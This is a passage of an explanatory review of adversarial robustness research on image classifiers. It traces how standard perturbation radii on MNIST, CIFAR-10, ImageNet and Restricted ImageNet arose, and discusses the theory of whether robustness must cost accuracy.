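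Later the same year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* described an ImageNet classifier trained on perturbed images. Each training image received a random radius of up to 16 grey levels, and the tests used radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The classifier withstood single-step attacks well, but the training helped little against attacks with many steps. A 2017 competition for attacks and defences at the NeurIPS machine learning conference also allowed perturbations of up to 16 levels. By 2018, 16 levels had become the usual radius for ImageNet defences.

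### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. For each training image x, the method finds a perturbed copy x + δ and penalizes the network if the two images get different logits. With z(x) for the logits of image x and λ for the weight of the penalty, the training loss is

adversarial training loss + λ · distance( z(x), z(x + δ) )

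The second term resembles the one in TRADES, but Kannan and her co-authors found their perturbations with targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the network give a particular wrong answer. They also included unmodified images in the ordinary training loss.

They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted PGD at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Other researchers quickly adopted the method as a baseline. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, for example, treats it as one of two state-of-the-art defences, alongside the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

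In July 2018 Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a network trained with the method and measured 0.6% accuracy under attack. They used the same radius and the same kind of attacker as the original claim, and the main difference was that they ran PGD for many more steps. They also found that the loss around each image was bumpier than for a standard network, which slows gradient-based attacks. Later that year Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined logit pairing on smaller datasets and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*.

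Engstrom and his co-authors argued that the defence departed in two ways from the worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues had used. It trained partly on unmodified images, which dilutes that loss. It also used targeted attacks, which search for a perturbation less damaging than the worst one because they aim for a single wrong answer when another might be easier to reach. These objections would apply at any radius, so the episode discredited the defence and its evaluation but did not prove that robustness at 16/255 was impossible.

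Xie and colleagues claimed a better result at 16/255 before the end of 2018. Their classifier had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features, and it kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps of targeted PGD. But training it took 128 graphics cards, which few research groups could afford.

Tsipras and colleagues published their paper in May 2018, two months before the re-evaluation, so their radius of 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet can't have been a response to it. Engstrom co-wrote both papers and may well have had doubts about ImageNet defences by then, but Tsipras and colleagues said they avoided the full dataset because training on it was difficult and took a lot of computation.

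### The fall to 4/255 and 2/255

From 2019, papers on ImageNet increasingly used radii of 2 or 4 grey levels. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers at 2/255 and reported about 40% accuracy under PGD. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter reached 43% at the same radius after 12 hours of training, and also trained a classifier at 4/255. Both papers aimed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Both teams seem to have chosen 2/255 because it was feasible, and neither paper's main claim depends on whether a person can see the perturbation.

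Qin and colleagues, by contrast, argued for a smaller radius in their 2019 paper, which introduced the locally linear regularization that Yang and colleagues later tested on Restricted ImageNet. They objected that changes of 16 grey levels are large enough to notice, and they made 4/255 their main ImageNet setting, where they reported 47% accuracy. Kurakin and his co-authors had defended 16/255 by arguing that people would hardly notice the change. Neither group relied on a controlled experiment with human viewers.

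The attacker's goal changed along with the radius. Kannan and Xie each reported results at 16/255 for targeted attacks, usually towards a randomly chosen class. Shafahi, Wong, Qin and their co-authors reported results for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. The difference is large on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack on a beagle can succeed by reaching another breed of hound, while a random target is more likely to be something unrelated, such as a teapot. The test therefore became easier by less than the drop from 16/255 to 4/255 suggests. For the same reason, the 42.6% at 16/255 and the 47% at 4/255 can't be compared to find out how much robustness a network loses as the radius grows.

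### How RobustBench fixed its reference radii

RobustBench turned these habits into fixed rules. Croce and colleagues wrote that they relied on thresholds "established in the literature", which are supposed to be small enough that the true label never changes, but they offered no new measurements to support that. RobustBench also followed earlier work in its choice of norms, starting with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because, according to its home page, researchers had studied them most.

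They kept to the familiar values because they wanted to test classifiers under the conditions that the classifiers' developers had trained for. They repeated Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark that had not done so and had used excessively large perturbations. A classifier trained at 8/255 may do badly at 16/255 even if nothing is wrong with its training method. The drawback is that the rule reinforces itself, because developers in turn train at the radius that the leaderboard uses.

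This probably also explains why the ImageNet radius is 4/255 and not 2/255. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet, the leaderboard had only six entries for the ℓ∞ norm. The public networks available to them included ones trained at 4/255 from both the MIT *robustness* library and Wong, Rice and Kolter. The library also distributed an ImageNet network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which is the most likely origin of that number.

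The classifiers on the ImageNet leaderboard take images of different sizes, a problem that had not arisen with CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues treated image size as a design choice, like the structure of the network. *RobustBench* justifies using 4/255 throughout on the grounds that the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value independently of the others. The limit per value is the same at any size, but a larger image gives the attacker more values to change, and Croce and colleagues conceded that the attacks' search spaces are not fully comparable. An ℓ2 radius would be even harder to justify across sizes because it limits the total change, which may be one reason the ImageNet ranking has no ℓ2 version.

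The documentation that Croce and colleagues distribute with the software still listed the same radii in 2026: 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The original paper also set an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but the documentation has no ℓ2 ranking for that dataset. It doesn't include MNIST or Restricted ImageNet, so their radii, 0.3 and 0.005 respectively, have stayed in use without a leaderboard.

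Changing a reference radius now would mean recomputing all the old scores, which would take a lot of computing time. The documentation lists 76 classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and an AutoAttack run on one fairly large network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics card. Most of the networks would also be tested at a radius they were not trained for.

Some critics consider the present values too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 "unrealistically strong", because simple detectors can pick out nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces at that radius, and few attacks would succeed against a system that rejected them. However, AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in 2017 and showed that attackers who take the detector into account could get past all of them. The ease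 of detecting AutoAttack's images is therefore weak evidence that 8/255 is too large.

Scionis and colleagues object to relying on any single radius and call the usual choice "arbitrary". That criticism is fair for 0.005 and 8/255, which came without a stated derivation, but less so for ImageNet. Researchers there argued first for 16/255 and then for 4/255, though both times they relied on their own view of what people would notice.

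## Why the radii differ: image size, contrast, distance between classes and difficulty of training

Nobody seems to have derived the Restricted ImageNet radius of 0.005 from a measurement, but there could be good reasons for it to be small. The MNIST radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, which is about six times the Restricted ImageNet radius. An explanation for one of these gaps may not work for the other.

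### Image size

For images with d pixel values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, so the same ε allows a larger total change on a larger image. PGD with signed steps tends to change most values by the full ε, so ε√d is a fair estimate of the ℓ2 length of the perturbations in a test.

| Dataset | Pixel values (d) | ℓ∞ radius | ε√d | ℓ2 radius in use |
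|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 64×64 | 12,288 | 0.005 | 0.55 | |
| Restricted ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.005 | 1.94 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

By this measure, 0.005 isn't a small radius on 224×224 photographs, because the corners of the ball lie slightly farther from the original image than they do on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 radius used for Restricted ImageNet is also larger, at twice the one for CIFAR-10. At 64×64 pixels, the size Yang and colleagues used, the corner distance drops to about a third of the CIFAR-10 figure. MNIST doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the smallest images but the ball that reaches farthest.

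There is some theory to suggest that ε√d is the right quantity to compare. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that this ignores how researchers set up networks. A unit with more inputs normally starts training with smaller weights, of typical size 1/√d. If an attacker moves each of d inputs by ε in the worst direction, the sum shifts by about

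ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

They proved that many kinds of deep network show the same growth before training. They expected the principle to extend to residual networks, such as the ResNet-50 that researchers commonly train on Restricted ImageNet, but their proof doesn't cover these.

If vulnerability grows this way, a radius that does equal damage at every image size must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. A 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so 8/255 should shrink by a factor of 7, to 0.0045. This is close to 0.005, but probably by coincidence, because I made several comparisons and any one match would have made the rule look good. In the other comparisons, the rule gives 0.016 for 64×64 images, 0.06 instead of 0.3 for MNIST, and 0.0022 for full-size photographs if we start from the 4/255 that Tsipras and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The usual radius on the full ImageNet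 is also three times 0.005, though the photographs are the same size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether vulnerability grows with image size in trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. Vulnerability to changes of 0.0008, a fifth of a grey level, grew in line with √d. Stronger adversarial training flattened this growth, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability no longer depended on image size, as if the networks first shrank the images back to 32×32.

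Unlike copied pixels, the pixels of a real photograph add information. For a second test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 images, much like Restricted ImageNet. With PGD training, networks achieved a much better balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the original 256×256 images than on shrunken copies. Large images are therefore not a handicap in themselves when networks are trained adversarially.

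Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked what the best possible classifier could do. They treated the set of all possible images as a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The chance that a random image from this class is misclassified, or lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different predicted label, is at least

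1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest probability density of the class. It equals 1 if the class spreads evenly over the cube and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, but distances within the cube grow with √d, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of them as d increases. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) says the result means that a perturbation with a tiny mean squared error is enough to leave the class, and calls the condition on class size reasonable for any classifier with more than two classes.

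The same bound holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but it is useless at a radius of 0.005. Even with U = 1, the term after the minus sign is about 32, so the lower bound on the chance is negative. U is also very large for real image classes, which are highly concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that U can completely cancel the effect of image size. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if the ℓ2 radius grows by a factor of b, because a classifier can average each block and then treat the image as an ordinary digit. Under the ℓ∞ norm the radius doesn't need to change, since the average of a block can't move by more than ε if none of its pixels does. Networks with standard training became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but adversarially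 trained ones behaved as predicted.

Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels. Both datasets have ten classes and nearly the same number of values per image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the enlarged MNIST. CIFAR-10 networks were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which vary more within each class. Image size therefore can't explain why researchers use a much smaller radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

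The geometry of the data explains only part of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the lowest error under attack that the data would allow for a classifier with the same standard error as the networks of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the estimate is 8.28%, close to the network's actual error of 10.70%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate is 29.21% but the network's error was 52.96%, so something other than this geometry must account for much of that error.

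### Contrast

The high contrast of the digits is a major reason the MNIST radius is so large. Most pixels are black, and most of the rest are close to white. A classifier can set every value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above 0.5 to 1 before processing the image further. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most, so this thresholding undoes both changes. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, mainly at the edges of strokes, can be pushed across the threshold.

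Networks learn a version of this trick without being told to. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), inspected an MNIST network after adversarial training at 0.3 and found that its first layer had learned filters of the form

z = max(0, α(x − ε))

with α above zero. Such a filter outputs zero until the pixel value x exceeds ε, so an attacker who starts from a black pixel can't activate it within the radius.

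The threshold protects the network only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The network had 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 0.3, but only 11.3% under ℓ2 attacks at a radius of 2, hardly better than the 8.5% of a network with standard training. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them past the threshold. The network thus resists most perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.4 if no pixel changes by more than 0.3, but without that limit, perturbations with a much smaller ℓ2 norm can fool it. The 8.4 in the table above therefore greatly overstates how robust an MNIST network is in general.

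Tramèr and Boneh also trained MNIST networks against the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms together (ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes). Networks trained against a single norm reached at least 71.8% accuracy under attacks in that norm. The best network trained against all three reached 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them.

Photographs have no comparable gap between dark and light values, so a threshold would destroy much of the picture. Contrast is therefore a good explanation of why training at 0.3 works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. It doesn't explain why the radii for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet differ, because both datasets consist of colour photographs.

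### Distance between classes

A radius is too large if it lets an attacker turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. One way to look for an upper limit is to measure the class separation, the smallest distance between two images with different labels. If this distance is more than twice the radius, no image can be within the radius of two images with different labels. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to its nearest neighbour with a different label on four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

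| Dataset | Radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Training distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The caption to their table gives the separation as "3× to 7×" the typical radius. That is true of the first three datasets, but on Restricted ImageNet the separation is 36 times the radius. The separation itself, 0.180, is close to CIFAR-10's 0.212. With the same ratio of radius to separation as on CIFAR-10, the Restricted ImageNet radius would be 0.026, or almost seven grey levels. Class separation therefore can't explain why the actual radius is six times smaller than on CIFAR-10.

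These figures leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three from SVHN: a very noisy image and both copies of a picture labelled once as a "1" and once as a "5". In Restricted ImageNet they found two very noisy images and three photographs that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. With the duplicates included, the separation would be zero. It is reasonable to discard such obvious labelling errors, but a minimum over hundreds of thousands of images evidently depends on a handful of them.

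As a control, Yang and colleagues assigned random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell to 0.231 on MNIST, 0.125 on CIFAR-10, 0.012 on SVHN and zero on Restricted ImageNet. They concluded that images from different classes are much farther apart than images from the same class.

The average distances support this conclusion much less strongly. On Restricted ImageNet, the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour was 0.492 with the real labels and 0.485 with random ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.479 and 0.476. Only MNIST showed a clear difference, 0.990 compared with 0.902. So for a typical photograph, the nearest image from another class is hardly farther away than the nearest image with a different random label. The minimum distance of zero on Restricted ImageNet with random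 labels comes from duplicate photographs that received different labels.

The ℓ∞ norm is also a crude way to compare photographs, because it depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Two nearly identical pictures of the same dog are far apart if one has a bright reflection that the other lacks. For almost any two MNIST digits, at least one pixel is black in one and white in the other, so the average distance is close to the maximum of 1. Yang and colleagues trained on 64×64 crops of Restricted ImageNet but didn't state the image size for these measurements. Shrinking an image tends to average out such extreme differences, so the separation at full size would probably be at least as large.

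### When people change their answer

Even when the photographs in a dataset are far apart, an attacker can create images between them, and some of these may look like another class to a person. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they found the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the radius permitted. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

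Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. All of the people gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits.

The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 doesn't always preserve the label, even though it is less than half the distance between classes. A classifier that always agreed with the human majority would change its answer on at least 21% of these digits, so its robust accuracy on them could be at most 79%. Mądry and colleagues reported 89.3% at the same radius. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of their score comes from keeping the original label on images that people would label differently.

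Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer case at 0.4, in a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered digits, but its label matched the people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the digits altered by hand, so the proof, though correct, guaranteed the wrong answer for many images.

They also showed that choosing a better radius can't fully solve the problem, because two changes of the same size can have very different effects on what a picture shows. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. Any radius large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple. A distance that always agreed with human labels would avoid this, but they proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing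 a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues studied the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network at a radius of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they also labelled the rest of the attacked test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

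Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid, meaning no longer recognizable as the original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The study is limited because the three people knew the project and the assumption about the other images is generous. It still suggests that 8/255 is close to the largest sensible radius on CIFAR-10 and is already too large for some images.

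No comparable evidence suggests that a radius of 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet is close to the point where a perturbation can change an image's true class. At 224×224 pixels, the largest perturbation within that radius has an ℓ2 norm of 1.94, a tenth of what it took to replace the goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a change of 16 grey levels made a cat look like a shower curtain, but that is more than twelve times the Restricted ImageNet radius. Label preservation is a reason to avoid radii much above 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but not a reason to use one as small as 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

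### Difficulty and cost of training

Tsipras and colleagues said they used fewer classes and images because training is difficult and computationally intensive. They didn't give these reasons for their choice of radius, so any link between training difficulty and the radius of 0.005 is an inference.

Computation alone is unlikely to explain the radius, because a PGD step takes as much computation in a small ball as in a large one. Yang and colleagues, for example, used ten steps of ε/5 to attack the networks on every dataset. Each step moved a pixel value by 0.02 on MNIST and by 0.001 on Restricted ImageNet, but the number of passes through the network was the same. A larger radius might increase computation indirectly, by requiring more steps or longer training.

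Difficulty of training is a more plausible explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy dropped quickly once they strengthened adversarial training beyond a certain point, even though many successful perturbations were still invisible to people at that point. Training can thus become too hard well before the radius becomes too large for people. Yang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 93% on training images and 44% on test images, compared with 90% and 82% on Restricted ImageNet. The smaller radius probably contributes to the better result on Restricted ImageNet, but the broader classes and a training set five times as large may also contribute.

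Tsipras and colleagues came close to justifying their choice of radius when they noted that very large radii would make training impossible, and that smaller ones were enough to make networks rely on the most robust features of an image. They wanted to compare networks trained with and without an attacker, so they needed a radius that changed what a network learned without preventing it from learning. A radius of 0.005 is large enough to defeat a network given standard training, which kept only 4.2% accuracy in the strongest test by Yang and colleagues, and small enough for adversarial training to succeed.

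Image size probably helps explain why such a small change is enough to fool a model with standard training, since the attacker can combine the effects of changes to up to 150,528 pixel values. The difficulty of training may explain why Tsipras and colleagues didn't use a larger radius. This is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet radii, but they never reported choosing the radius for this reason, and 0.01 might have worked just as well.

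### Are the usual radii too large or too small?

In a 2021 critique of RobustBench, Lorenz and colleagues argued that 8/255 is too large because detectors easily find AutoAttack's images. They also argued that such attacks become easier to detect as image resolution increases, so results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger photographs. But attackers can often evade detectors, and, more fundamentally, the radius is meant to keep the original label correct, not to keep the perturbation hidden. If a person can still see a horse in a noisy picture, a classifier should label it a horse, whether or not a detector would flag the noise.

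By that standard, the human tests are better evidence than detection rates, and they support a milder version of the objection. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark rather than reducing the radius for every image. Doing so raised the robust accuracy of their best network from 73.7% to 79.5%. But different attacks and networks produce different invalid images, so people would need to check a fixed list regularly.

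*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raised the opposite objection, that the usual radii are too small. It reviewed the security threats that researchers had used to justify work on small perturbations, and found few in which an attacker would have to make an imperceptible change to a given image. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and either would change the image by more than any radius in common use allows.

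Carlini and colleagues defended norm limits as a minimum test, which partly answers the objection that small radii exclude realistic changes to an image. A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because many of these changes lie far outside any sensible ℓ∞ ball. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.9% under rotations and shifts. For an MNIST network trained with a radius of 0.3, the figures were 91.4% and 0.2%. Shifting a digit turns some black pixels white, a change of almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a radius that large would also let the attacker replace the digit with any other.

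Training against both kinds of change helps, but the network is still more vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ perturbations as well as rotations and shifts, and it had 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. When the attacker could blend weaker versions of the two, accuracy fell to 56.0%. The objection by Gilmer and colleagues therefore counts more against norm limits as a model of security than against any particular radius.

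The objection that a real attacker needn't keep to such small changes is especially strong for Restricted ImageNet. An attacker who can edit a photograph has little reason to stop at 0.005, or about one grey level per pixel value, when larger changes would also go unnoticed. Tsipras and colleagues didn't present this radius as a realistic limit on such an attacker.

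## Whether robustness must cost accuracy at these radii

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, and the loss grows with the perturbation radius. Tsipras and colleagues trained separate networks at three ℓ∞ radii per dataset and measured these standard accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and radii | Standard training | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
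| MNIST: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 99.31 | 99.36 | 98.99 | 97.37 |
| CIFAR-10: 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 92.20 | 89.64 | 86.54 | 79.57 |

On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.1 does not lower standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy falls by under three points at 2/255 and by almost thirteen at 8/255. Adding unmodified images to half of each batch raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. The table has no row for Restricted ImageNet, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at the usual radius of 0.005 lowered standard accuracy on that dataset from 93.5% to 90.3%.

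Better training might remove these losses in accuracy, unless the data make them unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this can happen, but Yang and colleagues replied that it doesn't happen with ordinary image datasets.

### A distribution that forces a trade-off

The 2018 proof uses an artificial problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

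- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. One weak feature alone is hardly better than a coin toss, but the average of all d has the same mean, ηy, and a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, that mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches y 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore favours the weak features.

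An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their mean to −ηy, the mean of the other class, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this problem faces a version of the same difficulty. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's radius is at least 2η, then

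robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

The proof compares two error rates on unmodified examples: e_A, where x₁ agrees with the label, and e_D, where it disagrees. Together they give

standard error = p · e_A + (1 − p) · e_D

Now consider an attacked example with label +1 and x₁ = +1. Its weak features follow the distribution of class −1, so the classifier can't distinguish it from an unmodified example with label −1 and a misleading x₁. To get the attacked example right, it must answer +1, which is the wrong answer for the unmodified one. Going through the other cases in the same way gives

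accuracy under this attack = p · e_D + (1 − p) · e_A

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p · e_D + p²/(1 − p) · e_A. When p is at least 1/2, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the bound on accuracy under attack is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. A classifier reaches this bound if it makes all its errors on the 5% of examples with a misleading x₁. It then gets a fifth of those examples wrong, and its accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 20% = 19%. The bound rises to 76% at a standard accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a standard accuracy of 95%. A classifier that follows only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

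More data can't help, because the bound applies even when the whole distribution is known. The training method still matters. For linear classifiers with a common loss, Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training ends above 99% standard accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the classifier that uses only x₁.

### The threshold at 2η

The theorem applies only if the radius is at least 2η, where η is a property of the data. At smaller radii, robustness can require only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose again that p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, and that a classifier adds 2/√d times the sign of x₁ to the average of the weak features and predicts the sign of the total. The normal distribution gives it an accuracy of 99.2% without an attack, 93.0% at a radius of η and 15.1% at 2η.

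It is hard to say whether 0.005 is above or below such a threshold. If each of the 150,528 values in a full-size photograph were an independent weak feature, with η = 3/√d, the threshold would be 0.015 standard deviations. That is about 0.0035 on the pixel scale, since ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. For 64×64 images, the threshold would be about 0.012, so the usual radius falls between the two. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so this calculation can't show whether 0.005 is above the threshold for either size.

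Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier from standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. The classifier from adversarial training at a radius of 0.2 used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold, which the theory predicts will rise with the radius. This makes the mechanism plausible for real images, at least for a simple classifier at a large radius.

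### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues started from the distance between classes. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible images with different labels are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they defined the distance from an image x to class i as the distance to the nearest possible image of that class:

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

The classifier chooses the class with the smallest f_i. To see that it is robust, suppose x belongs to class y and an attacker moves it by at most r to x′.

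1. The original image x belongs to class y, so x′ is at most r from class y.
2. Every image of another class is at least 2r from x. By the triangle inequality, it is at least r from x′.

Class y is therefore still the nearest. A tie is possible if the attacker moves exactly r, so the guarantee holds only for radii smaller than r. At those radii, the classifier has 100% standard and robust accuracy. Dividing by r doesn't affect the choice of class. Yang and colleagues included the division to show that each f_i changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, which suggests training classifiers so that their outputs change slowly near the data.

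After a few bad images are removed, the closest training images with different labels in Restricted ImageNet are 0.180 apart. If the classes themselves were that far apart, the distance classifier would be perfect at any radius below 0.09, which is 18 times the usual radius.

This theorem is consistent with the 2018 theorem. In the artificial problem, the same features can occur with either label because a normal distribution has no outer limit and x₁ is sometimes misleading, so the classes are not r-separated for any r. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that no classifier for their problem is both robust and very accurate. They also argued that even where such a classifier exists, robust training might reduce networks' accuracy if the networks depend on features that an attacker can manipulate. The disagreement is therefore about what photographs are like and what networks learn from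 them.

### Separated samples and unknown classes

Yang and colleagues' theorem requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, but they could measure distances only between images in a dataset. They acknowledged this and argued that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test set.

That reply is weak because a sample from the 2018 distribution would pass the same test. Suppose the sample has 50,000 examples, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest of about 10,000 differences, so random variation alone keeps them far apart, and even the closest pair with different labels would be roughly 4.4 apart. That is more than 70 times the radius of 0.06 that the attacker needs, a better ratio than on Restricted ImageNet, yet no classifier can be both robust and very accurate on this distribution.

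Human judgements also cast doubt on whether the CIFAR-10 classes are separate at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some test images no longer looked like their original class after an attack at that radius. If an altered horse looks like a deer and counts as a possible deer picture, the two classes come within 8/255 of each other at that point, even though the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. One could object that such a noisy picture would never occur naturally. We have no similar evidence of label changes on Restricted ImageNet at 0.005, so the assumption of separate classes is more plausible there.

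### Networks trained on the test set

Even if a distance classifier exists, ordinary networks might not be able to represent it. To test this, Yang and colleagues included the test images in training. They used robust self-training, which adds a weighted loss on attacked images to the loss on unmodified ones. Standard accuracy was at least 99.99% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 99.98% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

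The networks had standard architectures, so size and structure don't prevent a network from being both accurate and robust on these images. But the networks were trained on the labels for these images, and a large enough network could presumably also memorize a sample from the 2018 distribution, where the trade-off on new examples is certain.

Yang and colleagues didn't report a network trained with the test images for Restricted ImageNet, and didn't say why. In their main experiments, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of only about 90% on its own training images at a radius of 0.005. Training with the test images might still have brought robust accuracy close to 100%, as it did on CIFAR-10, where the figure in the main experiments was 93%. The argument that an accurate and robust classifier exists for Restricted ImageNet, the dataset with the smallest radius, therefore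 rests only on the measured distances.

### From existence to learning

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a network with roughly N · d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify all of N separated training images with d values each. This is consistent with the results of training on the test set.

Li and colleagues proved that for some separated classes, robust accuracy on new images requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This is true even if a linear classifier can separate the classes, and however small the radius is. If the images lie on a surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d, the required size grows exponentially with k instead.

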